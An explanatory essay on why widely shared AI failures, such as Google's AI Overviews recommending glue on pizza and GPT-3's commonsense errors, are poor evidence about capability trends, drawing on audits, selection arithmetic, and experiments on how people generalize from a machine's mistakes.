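# Why striking public failures of AI models mislead forecasts of capability trends

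## What a single failure can and cannot show about a trend

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. Its developers train it on a huge amount of text, mainly by having it predict the next piece of a passage, and then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. A benchmark result is usually one number, such as the percentage of questions a model got right.

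Most people judge AI models by their own use and by examples that other people share. The most widely shared examples are often absurd failures, as when chatbots that could write working software miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Since 2020, many commentators have taken such failures as signs that progress in AI is slow or has stopped.

Inferring a trend from a single failure confuses a model's capability level, which is what it can do at one date, with a capability trend, which is how that level changes over time. A failure is one observation of the level, since it shows that a particular model gave a wrong output for a particular input on a particular day. Identifying a trend requires applying the same measure at several dates, for example by giving the models of 2024, 2025 and 2026 the same questions and scoring them in the same way. The research group METR does this with the length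 of task that models can complete, which it calls their "time horizon".

One failure can still be very informative about a system's current level of capability. It refutes any claim that the system never makes that kind of mistake. If one such mistake could kill somebody, that may be all a person needs to know to decide whether to rely on the system today.

### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews to all its users in the United States. These are short answers, generated by a language model, that appear above the ordinary search results. Within about two weeks people were sharing dozens of bad ones. The blogger John Gruber (2024) recorded the overview for "how many rocks should i eat", which stated that geologists at UC Berkeley recommended at least one small rock per day. Another overview suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to pizza sauce to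 make the cheese stick.

The model took both pieces of advice from jokes on the web. The advice to eat rocks came from an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper. ResFrac, a company that makes geological software, had reposted the article because the photograph showed one of its advisers, according to a note the company added to its repost, *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021). Pixel Envy's *Google's A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza* pointed out that the glue advice came from a Reddit user's joke, which was then 11 years old. Other errors came from misread pages. Fortune (2024) described an overview that said Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, graduated from college in 2005. The source was a school's list of alumni who share names with presidents.

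Google explained the failure in a blog post, *AI Overviews*. Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat, and almost no serious web pages covered the question. Google called this a "data void". The search system found the reposted satire, and the model summarized it faithfully. The company said it had since made more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical queries and limits on the use of satire and forum posts.

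Google also said in the post that it had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. Those policies cover harmful or obscene material, not factual errors such as a wrong date, so the figure doesn't measure how often the answers were false. On accuracy, Google said only that its tests put AI Overviews "on par" with featured snippets, the extracts from web pages that the search engine also displays, and gave no figure for either. Featured snippets are a doubtful standard for accuracy. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy and found that the overview and the snippet on the same results page were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases.

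### What later audits measured

At the request of The New York Times, the AI startup Oumi measured the error rate of Google's AI overviews. It ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a benchmark of hard factual questions built by OpenAI, in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Times article, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reported that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, which means the error rate fell by two-fifths in four months, from 15% to 9%.

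Over the same months, the share of correct answers that linked to pages that did not fully support them rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) gives a stricter comparison, limited to the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews and sources both times. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The gain in accuracy amounts to about eight answers, so its exact size deserves little weight. But the two measures clearly moved in opposite directions, so whether AI Overviews improved that winter depends on which measure is used.

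Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people really search for. Other critics disliked the use of AI models as graders. These are fair objections to the score from each run, but they matter less for the change between runs. A faulty answer key or an odd choice of questions distorts both scores in roughly the same way, so much of the distortion cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Still, results for one product on two dates are weak evidence of a trend.

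Two further audits from 2026 show how results vary with the measure. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April and broke the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. They contradicted or conflicted with 4.1%, and their retrievable text did not address the other 7.0%. In September, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google and had a language model grade the overviews against physicians' checklists. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points available for accuracy. Where a checklist anticipated a particular inaccurate or potentially harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained it.

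There is no evidence that accuracy collapsed between February, when the headline figure was 91%, and September, when it was 54%, because the two audits measured different things. Oumi checked whether an overview contained one short fact, while the physicians' checklists award and deduct points for many details of a long medical answer. Each audit describes a level of accuracy, but only Oumi's two runs, which used the same questions, are evidence about the trend. As a finding about the level, however, the health audit is far more troubling than the glue incident.

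### The arithmetic of selection

Picking examples because they are striking creates a selection effect, a distortion that is easy to underestimate when a system has very many users.

Suppose a search engine answers a billion queries a day and gives an absurd answer to one in every million, or 1,000 a day. If engineers cut the error rate to one in ten million while use grows to ten billion queries a day, the search engine will still give 1,000 absurd answers a day. Each answer is then a tenth as likely to be absurd, but someone who follows the subject through screenshots of failures would see no change.

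A few good screenshots will keep a joke about a model going for a week. If use stayed at a billion queries a day, engineers could cut absurd answers from 1,000 a day to one, and the public would still have enough material for jokes.

Growth on this scale is realistic. According to a count cited by Xu and colleagues, AI Overviews spread from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories in 2025, and Agnoli and colleagues put the audience at 2.5 billion people a month. The Times applied the 9% error rate from Oumi's results to more than 5 trillion searches a year and got tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That assumes every search produces an overview. Xu and colleagues saw one on only 13.7% of their trending queries, and at that rate the total would be nearer 7 million an hour. That is still a very large number, but it depends on both the error rate and the volume of searches,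 so it can rise even while the error rate falls.

Famous failures are also a poor sample because some of them never happened. Google complained of many faked screenshots, including invented advice about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant. Developers also have a motive to fix whatever becomes famous. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search* that he had heard that companies use the term "screenshot attacks" internally for bugs whose main danger is an embarrassing picture. So the disappearance of a famous failure is weak evidence of progress, just as its appearance is weak evidence of stagnation. The advice to put glue on pizza also came back for a while. 9to5Google reported that a search for how much glue to add to pizza produced an overview based on news coverage of the original mistake.

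Striking successes are selected too, so they deserve the same discount as striking failures. Companies choose their demonstrations, and a model's most brilliant answer circulates without the dull or wrong ones around it. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a report chapter prepared under the roboticist Rodney Brooks, reports that 79% of respondents to a survey of the AI research community disagreed that the current perception of AI matched reality. The chapter interprets this to mean that most of them thought AI was overblown. Only 36% of those surveyed chose to answer this part, so the figure also has a selection problem, as the chapter acknowledges.

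### How far one failure should move an opinion

Probability theory offers a way to put a number on this. Take two hypotheses, that AI progress is fast and that it has stalled. The evidence is that some new absurd answer became famous this month. The likelihood ratio compares how probable that evidence is under each hypothesis, and it sets how far the odds should shift:

new odds of a stall = old odds × P(famous failure | stalled) ÷ P(famous failure | fast)

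If progress has stalled, a famous failure this month is practically certain (a probability of about 1.0). If progress is fast, the arithmetic above suggests that one is still almost certain (about 0.99). A famous failure is therefore only about 1.01 times as likely under a stall (1.0 ÷ 0.99). A person who began by giving a stall a 50% chance should raise that to 50.25%. Twelve such months in a row, treated as independent, would raise it to 53%. On these assumptions, a month without a famous failure would be far more informative, but hardly anyone would notice it.

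This argument depends on the 0.99, the assumed chance of a famous failure in any given month of fast progress. Someone who believes that half of those months would pass without one should use 0.5 instead. The ratio then becomes 2, and after a year of monthly failures a stall would look almost certain.

Odd failures kept appearing after Oumi measured the rise in AI Overviews' accuracy. In May 2026 AI Overviews mishandled searches for single words such as "ignore" and "remember", and in June a Reddit user who had searched for "you mean a lot to me" complained that the overview seemed to be flirting, according to Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*. Straight Arrow's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* reported that a Google spokesperson conceded that nonsensical prompts were still likely to cause strange overviews.

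Evidence would shift the odds between a stall and fast progress if it were more likely under one than the other. One example is a failure rate that stays the same across several generations of models. Researchers could fix 1,000 questions in advance, keep them private so that no developer can train on them, and test three successive models. If the share of wrong answers stayed the same, and that result had a probability of 0.8 under a stall and 0.05 under fast progress (illustrative numbers), the ratio would be 16, and even odds would become a 94% probability of a stall. The questions must leave room for improvement, because scores already near the maximum can't rise much even if models progress quickly. The result would also apply only to the skill tested. If models kept mistaking jokes for facts at the same rate, that would show that they had stopped getting better at spotting jokes, not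 that AI had stopped improving in general.

### Questions that people ask for the wrong answer

People went looking for many of these absurd answers rather than noticing them by accident. *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* (Sarkar, 2025) bases an argument about the purpose of such answers on this.

A person who types "how many rocks should I eat" already knows the answer and wants something to laugh at and pass on, so a sensible reply is a letdown. Sarkar therefore distinguishes an answer that is superficially correct from one that is "discursively correct", meaning that it supplies what the conversation around it calls for. The rock answer is superficially wrong but discursively correct. Sarkar argues that once enough people send the same query for the same reason, it is natural to assume that anyone who types it wants to join in the joke. The joke also depends on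 everyone involved imagining a naive user who asks in earnest and believes the reply, though almost nobody is such a user.

Sarkar therefore advises researchers to stop using these examples in papers and talks to illustrate AI failure. Researchers like them because they are short and funny and the mistake is obvious. Sarkar recalls a workshop talk, nominally about responsible AI, that consisted of little more than screenshots of stupid answers. Sarkar argues that such examples take up space that could go to real harms, and make the serious cases presented beside them seem silly too. They also make the search for failures look like mischief, although more rigorous methods exist, such as red-teaming, in which testers systematically attack a system to find its weaknesses.

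Calling the rock answer "correct" goes too far, because it exposed a real weakness with satire that led Google to change its systems. Sarkar's essay is also interpretive and doesn't count who typed what or why. But the point about motive still holds, and it matters for trends. When people deliberately look for failures, the number of sightings depends heavily on how many people are looking, so a rise in sightings may mean only that more people have joined in.

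Sarkar acknowledges that the argument applies only to answers the audience can easily see are absurd. Readers may believe other answers. Agnoli and colleagues describe a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped its head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the pages it cited. Nobody would share such an answer for fun, and a parent can't easily tell that anything is wrong with it.

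### Jagged capability profiles

Sarkar gives "How can AI take your job? It can't even spell strawberry!" as one typical example of this humor. The joke relies on the rule that someone who fails at an easy task will also fail at a hard one. This rule works fairly well for people but badly for language models, which have a jagged capability profile. They perform very well on some tasks and poorly on others that people find no harder.

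The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 realistic consulting tasks, those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks on average, worked 25.1% faster and produced results that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality. The researchers also picked one task that they expected to be beyond the model's ability. On that task, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct solution than those without it.

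GPT-4 and the figures are long out of date, but the image of the frontier has lasted. Ethan Mollick, one of the authors, described it as an invisible wall in a passage that NAB Amplify quotes. A sonnet and a poem of exactly 50 words look about equally difficult, yet in 2023 they were on opposite sides of the wall. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularized the term "jagged intelligence", giving the example of models that could solve complex mathematics problems but got wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger.

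In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) argues that a better model is not necessarily less jagged. He pictures a model's knowledge as pylons under a bridge. The model is reliable near a pylon, but in the middle of a long gap its answers are guesses. Suppose the gaps alternate between 2 meters and 8 meters. The average gap is 5 meters, but a person crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance on short gaps and 80% on long ones, so the average gap underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Users therefore meet the weak spots more often than the plain average suggests.

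Doubling the number of pylons shortens the gaps to 1 and 4 meters. The average gap beneath the walker falls to 3.4 meters, half of what it was, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer gaps. In the full version of the model, the pylons are placed at random with an average density λ. The average gap is then 1/λ, while the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. Increasing λ shrinks both averages, but the second remains twice the first. Reliability therefore rises but stays just as uneven in relative terms, and surprising failures continue to appear even as benchmark scores improve.

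The result depends on new knowledge arriving at random. Real developers aim some of their work at the failures that embarrassed them, as Google did after its AI search results recommended eating rocks, and that could make performance more even in exactly the areas the public notices. But people hunting for a screenshot look for the longest gap they can find, while the walker in Gans's bridge analogy crosses with no particular purpose.

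The model also doesn't explain why the gaps lie where they do, which is harder to establish. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studies this question with a small artificial task whose correct intermediate steps are known. A network had to compute some sums from a board of records, then use one of them, together with what came before, to predict the next board. It learned the sums unevenly, which accounted for part of its uneven accuracy on the predictions. In a large commercial model, researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires, let alone whether the model performs them. The cause of a famous failure is therefore usually unknown when it is reported, which makes it hard to tell whether the next model will repeat it.

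## Experiments on what people infer from a machine's mistakes

Jokes about AI and the spelling of "strawberry" depend on judging a machine as if it were a person. Psychologists and economists have tested in experiments whether people do this. One influential set of experiments predates chatbots and used a simple statistical formula.

### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and used real applications to predict how well MBA students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same data.

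The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned how far off each was. Another saw the model's predictions and errors, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each prediction within 5 percentile points of the truth.

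The model was more accurate than the participants, missing by an average of 23 percentile points against their 27 among those who saw both sets of practice predictions. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across all five experiments, 83% of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. In an analysis limited to these people, the aversion remained in three of the four experiments where it could be tested, but was no longer statistically significant in the fourth.

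Two of the experiments used an easier task, guessing where each US state ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Participants made nearly twice as much error as the model, but seeing the model's results still made people less willing to use it. The researchers ran the second of these experiments as a larger repeat because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

Participants in the first experiment also rated their confidence in the model and in themselves on a scale from 1 to 5. The control group gave the model 3.04 and themselves 2.70, so they did not start out distrusting the model. People who had seen only the model's errors gave it 2.49. People who had seen only their own errors gave themselves 2.47, a smaller drop from the control group's rating that could be due to chance.

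Anyone who expected a sophisticated model to be nearly perfect had good reason to think less of it after seeing it miss by 23 points on average. But switching to a forecaster that missed by more was a mistake.

Later work limits the finding. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. Both results can hold if people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors, as the confidence ratings suggest. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users can edit an answer or ask again, so they may be more forgiving than the participants in the 2015 experiments.

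People who know a chatbot mainly through screenshots of its most striking errors are in a worse position than those participants, who saw a random sample of the model's predictions.

### The human generalization function

A famous failure also leads people to draw conclusions about other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people draw such conclusions. They use the term "human generalization function" for the rule by which a person who has seen a model answer one question forms an expectation about how it will answer another.

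In an online survey, respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had done on another question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks. MMLU has exam-style questions in subjects such as law and mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard has tasks that its makers chose because they were difficult for language models.

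For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Few would take a correct answer about a television sitcom as much evidence of skill at arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and over seven rounds they steered the survey towards those pairs. They collected 18,972 responses in all. Because the survey favoured such pairs, the data are good evidence of how people generalize when they do, but not of how often they do so in daily life.

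People were more likely to revise their estimates after a wrong answer than after a right one. Across 10,000 random pairs, the trained BERT model predicted an average 46% chance that a person would revise an estimate after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one. The difficulty of the question also mattered. A correct answer to a basic question about color was unlikely to change anyone's view of how the LLM would do on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. One respondent explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

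Right answers can mislead too, as one pair from the study shows. The first question supposes that disposable income is $10,000 and consumption is $8,000, and that saving rises by $10 for every extra $100 of income. One of the options is that the marginal propensity to consume, the share of extra income that people spend, is 0.80. This is tempting because people in the example spend 80% of their total income. But they spend $90 of each extra $100, so the correct figure is 0.90. Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, answered this question correctly. Respondents who saw a correct answer to it became more confident that the model would also get this sum right:

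((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7))

The first half comes to 8 − 5 = 3 and the second to −2 + 3 − 7 = −6, so the answer is −3. Llama 2 got it wrong. If a person had answered the economics question correctly, it would have been safe to infer that they could also do the sum, since someone who can tell marginal from average spending can usually add and multiply small numbers.

This kind of mistake can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn before multivariable. A user who knows the first model can do only arithmetic will ask it only arithmetic questions, and all its answers will be right. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all mathematics. If that user asks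 equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of the answers will be wrong.

To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. For a single question, the score is:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's expectation that it will be correct, and α is the extra weight on questions that the model gets wrong. α is 1 for someone who relies on a model whenever they are at least 50% confident in it, and 99 for someone who demands 99% confidence.

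Llama 2 got the sum wrong, so y is 0. If a respondent saw the economics answer and became 80% rather than 60% confident that the model would get the sum right (illustrative figures), their score would fall from 0.4α to 0.2α. When α is 1, the loss is 0.2, which better predictions on other questions can make up for. When α is 99, the loss is 19.8, while no question that the model gets right can add more than 1. The cautious user's score therefore depends almost entirely on how much they doubt the model on the questions it gets wrong.

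Vafa and colleagues compared eight models on 500 pairs of questions and rescaled the scores from 0 to 1. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 came first with 0.569, and the much weaker Alpaca came last with 0.466. At the 99% threshold, the two switched places, with Alpaca first at 0.392 and GPT-4 last at 0.379. This is likely because a model that is usually right gives people more correct answers to generalize from, so they also expect it to succeed on the questions it fails.

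The reversal is weak evidence because the gap of 0.013 is small for a sample of 500 pairs, and the expectations were BERT's estimates of what people would think. The disappearance of GPT-4's large lead is stronger evidence.

In a smaller test in the same study, respondents saw answers to high-school chemistry questions and logic puzzles without knowing whether a person or a language model had given them. Their expectations about the next answer were more accurate when the source was a person. The test covered only two kinds of question and 15 people's answers, but it directly supports the idea that a rule of thumb that works for people works less well for language models.

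### Projecting human difficulty

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) explains why an easy mistake does so much damage to people's opinion of an AI, starting from how people judge other people. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a strong student solves an easy problem 99% of the time and a hard one 60% of the time, while a weak student solves the easy one 80% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. The weak student is 20 times as likely as the strong one to fail the easy problem (20% ÷ 1%), but only 2.25 times as likely to fail the hard one (90% ÷ 40%). If a teacher initially thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak, a failure on the easy problem makes it 95% likely that the student is weak, while a failure on the hard problem makes it only 69% likely. By the same logic, success on the hard problem is much stronger evidence of ability than success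 on the easy one.

This reasoning is sound for students but can go wrong for a machine that handles some tasks people find hard and fails at others they find easy. Dreyfuss and Raux call the error "human projection".

The researchers used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics study and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67% on average, but its success had almost no relation to how hard people found a problem. The researchers then paid 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's results accurately and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person.

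Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find harder. Their expectations fell with difficulty about half as steeply as they did for a human (slopes of −0.32 and −0.65), so they allowed for some difference between machines and people, but not enough. They then learned how ChatGPT had done on one other problem. A failure lowered their expectations more if people found that problem easy, and a success raised them more if people found it hard.

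Projection can also lead people to rely on AI too much. In another experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easier type of problem and 23% of the harder type, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants then chose who would handle ten new problems of each type. The best plan was to give the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI, for an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for everything.

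When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants used it for everything and 55% found the best plan. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", 15% used it for everything and 73% found the best plan. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. But many participants had drawn an all-or-nothing conclusion even after 60 rounds of feedback.

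The field experiment is closest to what happens with famous failures. It used Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData.org that answers parents' questions but sometimes answers a different question from the one asked. Dreyfuss and Raux assembled pairs of these failures from real conversations. In each pair, users had asked the same thing in different words and parents had rated the two answers as equally useless, but one mistake was more like one a person might make. Their example is a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where in the car to install the seat wouldn't help, but the mistake is understandable, whereas advice on brands of baby food would be bizarre.

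The researchers showed 451 current or expecting parents the understandable failures and 454 others the bizarre ones. Confidence in the chatbot's performance fell 80% further in the second group. Participants could then choose a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles. Of those who had seen understandable failures, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen bizarre ones. In the first group, 3.3% went on to use the chatbot, Dewey, compared with 1.3% in the second. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the choice of link is the more reliable result.

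Dreyfuss and Raux regard the stronger reaction as a mistake, because parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful. But participants saw only failures and had no way to know this. A system that confuses car seats with baby food might well be worse than one that stays on topic. The experiment shows that people react more strongly to a bizarre error than to an equally useless ordinary one, but it doesn't establish that they would be wrong to do so with every chatbot.

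In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted which choices GPT-4o would make on a person's behalf in a series of decision problems. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. The experiment concerned preferences rather than mistakes, but it also suggests that people use human behavior as a guide to how machines will behave.

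By late 2026 all these models are several generations old, and newer ones fail at different things. People may also judge models differently now. Vafa and colleagues expected that the human generalization function might shift as people came to understand language models better, and recommended repeating the survey over time.

### Present ability and expectations for 2030

In all of these experiments, participants judged what an existing system could do, and nobody asked them how good its successors would be. Dreyfuss and Raux come closest to studying the pace of progress in an appendix, where they present a mathematical model of AI that improves over time. In the model, people who project human difficulty onto AI adopt it later than a rational user would, and then use it even for tasks that people do better. That would explain a slow reaction to progress, but the experiments did not test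 it.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, compared its staff's views of present and future AI with those of US adults. Park's Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the method. In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own employees. Both groups considered eight tasks, ranging from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and said when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional.

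The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but very different expectations. Among staff, 91% thought AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, as did 39% of US adults. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

The public's ratings of AI's present abilities were not far below the staff's, so a poor opinion of today's AI can't be the whole explanation for the low forecasts. The public had not dismissed AI, either. In an earlier survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared AI would cause job losses.

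Sacher and colleagues also found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups seem to reason alike about the consequences of capable AI but disagree about how capable it will become. Staff were also more likely to report large time savings, with 59% saying AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Staff who use each new model as it arrives have also had more chances to see the trend, which may explain part of the gap.

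Anthropic's staff are far from a neutral comparison group, because the company has a commercial interest in high expectations and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply for a job there. The 91% shows what these employees believe, and their accuracy has to be judged from the forecasting record. The questionnaires also differed. According to Park, the public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. The analysis left these people out. Counting them as doubters would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the figure rose to 44%, so opinion may also be changing.

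The surveys didn't ask whether respondents had seen any famous failures. A person can judge today's models accurately and still take a miscounted word as a sign that the technology is near its limit. To measure how often that happens, researchers would have to show such failures to a random half of a sample, then ask everyone about current models and those of 2030.

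## Predictions based on the failures of GPT-3 and DALL-E 2

Between 2020 and 2022, several well-known critics published the exact prompts that a model had failed, along with what they thought the failures meant. Anyone could give the same prompts to later models and see whether the conclusions held up.

### Grape juice and a table saw

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. The model lacked the later training that makes a chatbot answer questions, so it continued whatever text a user gave it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published six of its worst continuations in an article for MIT Technology Review, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). In one prompt, a thirsty person with a bad cold absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for the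 living-room doorway. GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw and removing the top half.

Marcus and Davis thought GPT-3 failed the grape juice example because stories about someone who can't smell a drink and swallows it anyway usually involve poison, and GPT-3 had learned which words tend to follow such a story. They concluded that it had learned correlations between words and nothing about the world. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had the same weaknesses, and they wrote that a hundred times more data had helped "but only a bit".

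Marcus and Davis (2020) also published their full results in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. GPT-3 succeeded in 71 of 157 tests, failed in 70 and gave flawed answers in 16. Marcus and Davis had first tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those it handled well without keeping a record of them. They therefore called the totals "essentially meaningless" and warned other researchers not to use the list of tests to measure progress.

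Most of the prompts were run twice, once with GPT-3 always choosing the most probable next token (a chunk of text) and once with some randomness. The randomness made a large difference. With it, GPT-3 suggested taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis counted as a success. Another of the six printed failures began with someone stirring lemonade with a cigarette and ended with the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. Without randomness, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which they also counted as a success. So GPT-3 had already passed at least two of the six prompts that the article presented as failures.

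### Two retests that seemed to disagree

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the six prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 and scored it 4.5 out of 6 (*My Bet*, 2022). In the newer model's answers, the drinker took a sip to find out whether grape juice spoiled the taste, and the table's legs were removed instead of the door being sawn in half. Alexander also tried nine prompts that Marcus had used against GPT-2, and the newer model passed five to seven of them, depending on how strictly the answers were graded.

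Alexander blamed some of the remaining failures on the prompts. One prompt was "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", and the model continued with "Spanish". Most people from Trenton, New Jersey, speak English, but an American writing in English would be unlikely to mention being fluent in it. When Alexander asked directly for the person's most likely first language, the model answered English.

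He concluded that the deficiencies Marcus listed tended to disappear within a year or two. He argued that these examples were no evidence for Marcus's claim that GPT models lack some essential part of human intelligence, since the next model could handle them, but he didn't conclude that the claim was wrong.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then reran their list, cut to 80 examples, on the new version. The success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. The new version now answered that the table should be turned sideways, but it got wrong a sum that GPT-3 had got right in 2020. When six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, it answered that there are five frogs instead of seven.

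Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. This is a serious flaw. If a model passes each of 100 prompts half the time, at random, it will fail about 50 on the first run. If a tester reruns only those 50, the same model will pass about 25 and seem to have overcome half of its errors. Two of Alexander's four clear successes, the table and the cigarette, were on prompts that the 2020 model could already pass.

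The full rerun included so few tests that chance could easily account for the gain of five percentage points. If we assume for simplicity that the tests were independent, the results fit anything from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 18. The grading was also strict. Davis and Marcus failed a continuation about eating soup without a spoon because it suggested asking for a fork, though they called the rest fine. They agreed that the new model was much less likely to produce something "risibly bizarre". Someone who followed GPT-3 through its funniest mistakes would therefore have seen a big improvement, even though the share of answers with no mistakes had barely changed.

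### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

The same month, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, described a different kind of failure in The Economist. His article, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, reported GPT-3's answers to questions that he and his colleague David Bender had invented. When they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 2016. It also answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast.

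Hofstadter called GPT-3's answers "cluelessly clueless" because, he said, the model had no idea that it had no idea. He inferred that there were no concepts behind its words. He allowed that some future combination of neural networks might recognize absurd questions. He thought machine consciousness was at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to that.

One objection was that GPT-3 had not been told that some questions might be nonsense. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a LessWrong post, described a prompt that told the model to reply "yo be real" to any nonsensical question, which it then often did. But commenters who tried the same prompt also got "yo be real" in reply to a sensible question about President Harding's great-grandparents. Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense, and ran an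 experiment to test this.

One commenter on the post argued that the warning made the task far easier. By Bayes' rule, if one question in 10,000 is nonsense, a reader needs evidence about 40,000 times as likely to appear in a nonsense question as in a sensible one to become 80% sure that a particular question is nonsense. If the reader knows that a third of the questions are nonsense, evidence 8 times as likely is enough, and an odd pair of words such as "transported Egypt" might supply it. GPT-3's success with a warning was therefore weak evidence that it understood the questions. But its failure without one was also weaker evidence of hollowness than Hofstadter supposed, because a system can have some grasp of bridges and still not overcome such a strong expectation that questions make sense.

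Later models answered correctly without the warning. Another commenter reported that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, got Hofstadter's examples right. In 2023, *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* reported trying a few of them on GPT-4, which also got them right. These were informal checks of a few questions that had been on the web for months.

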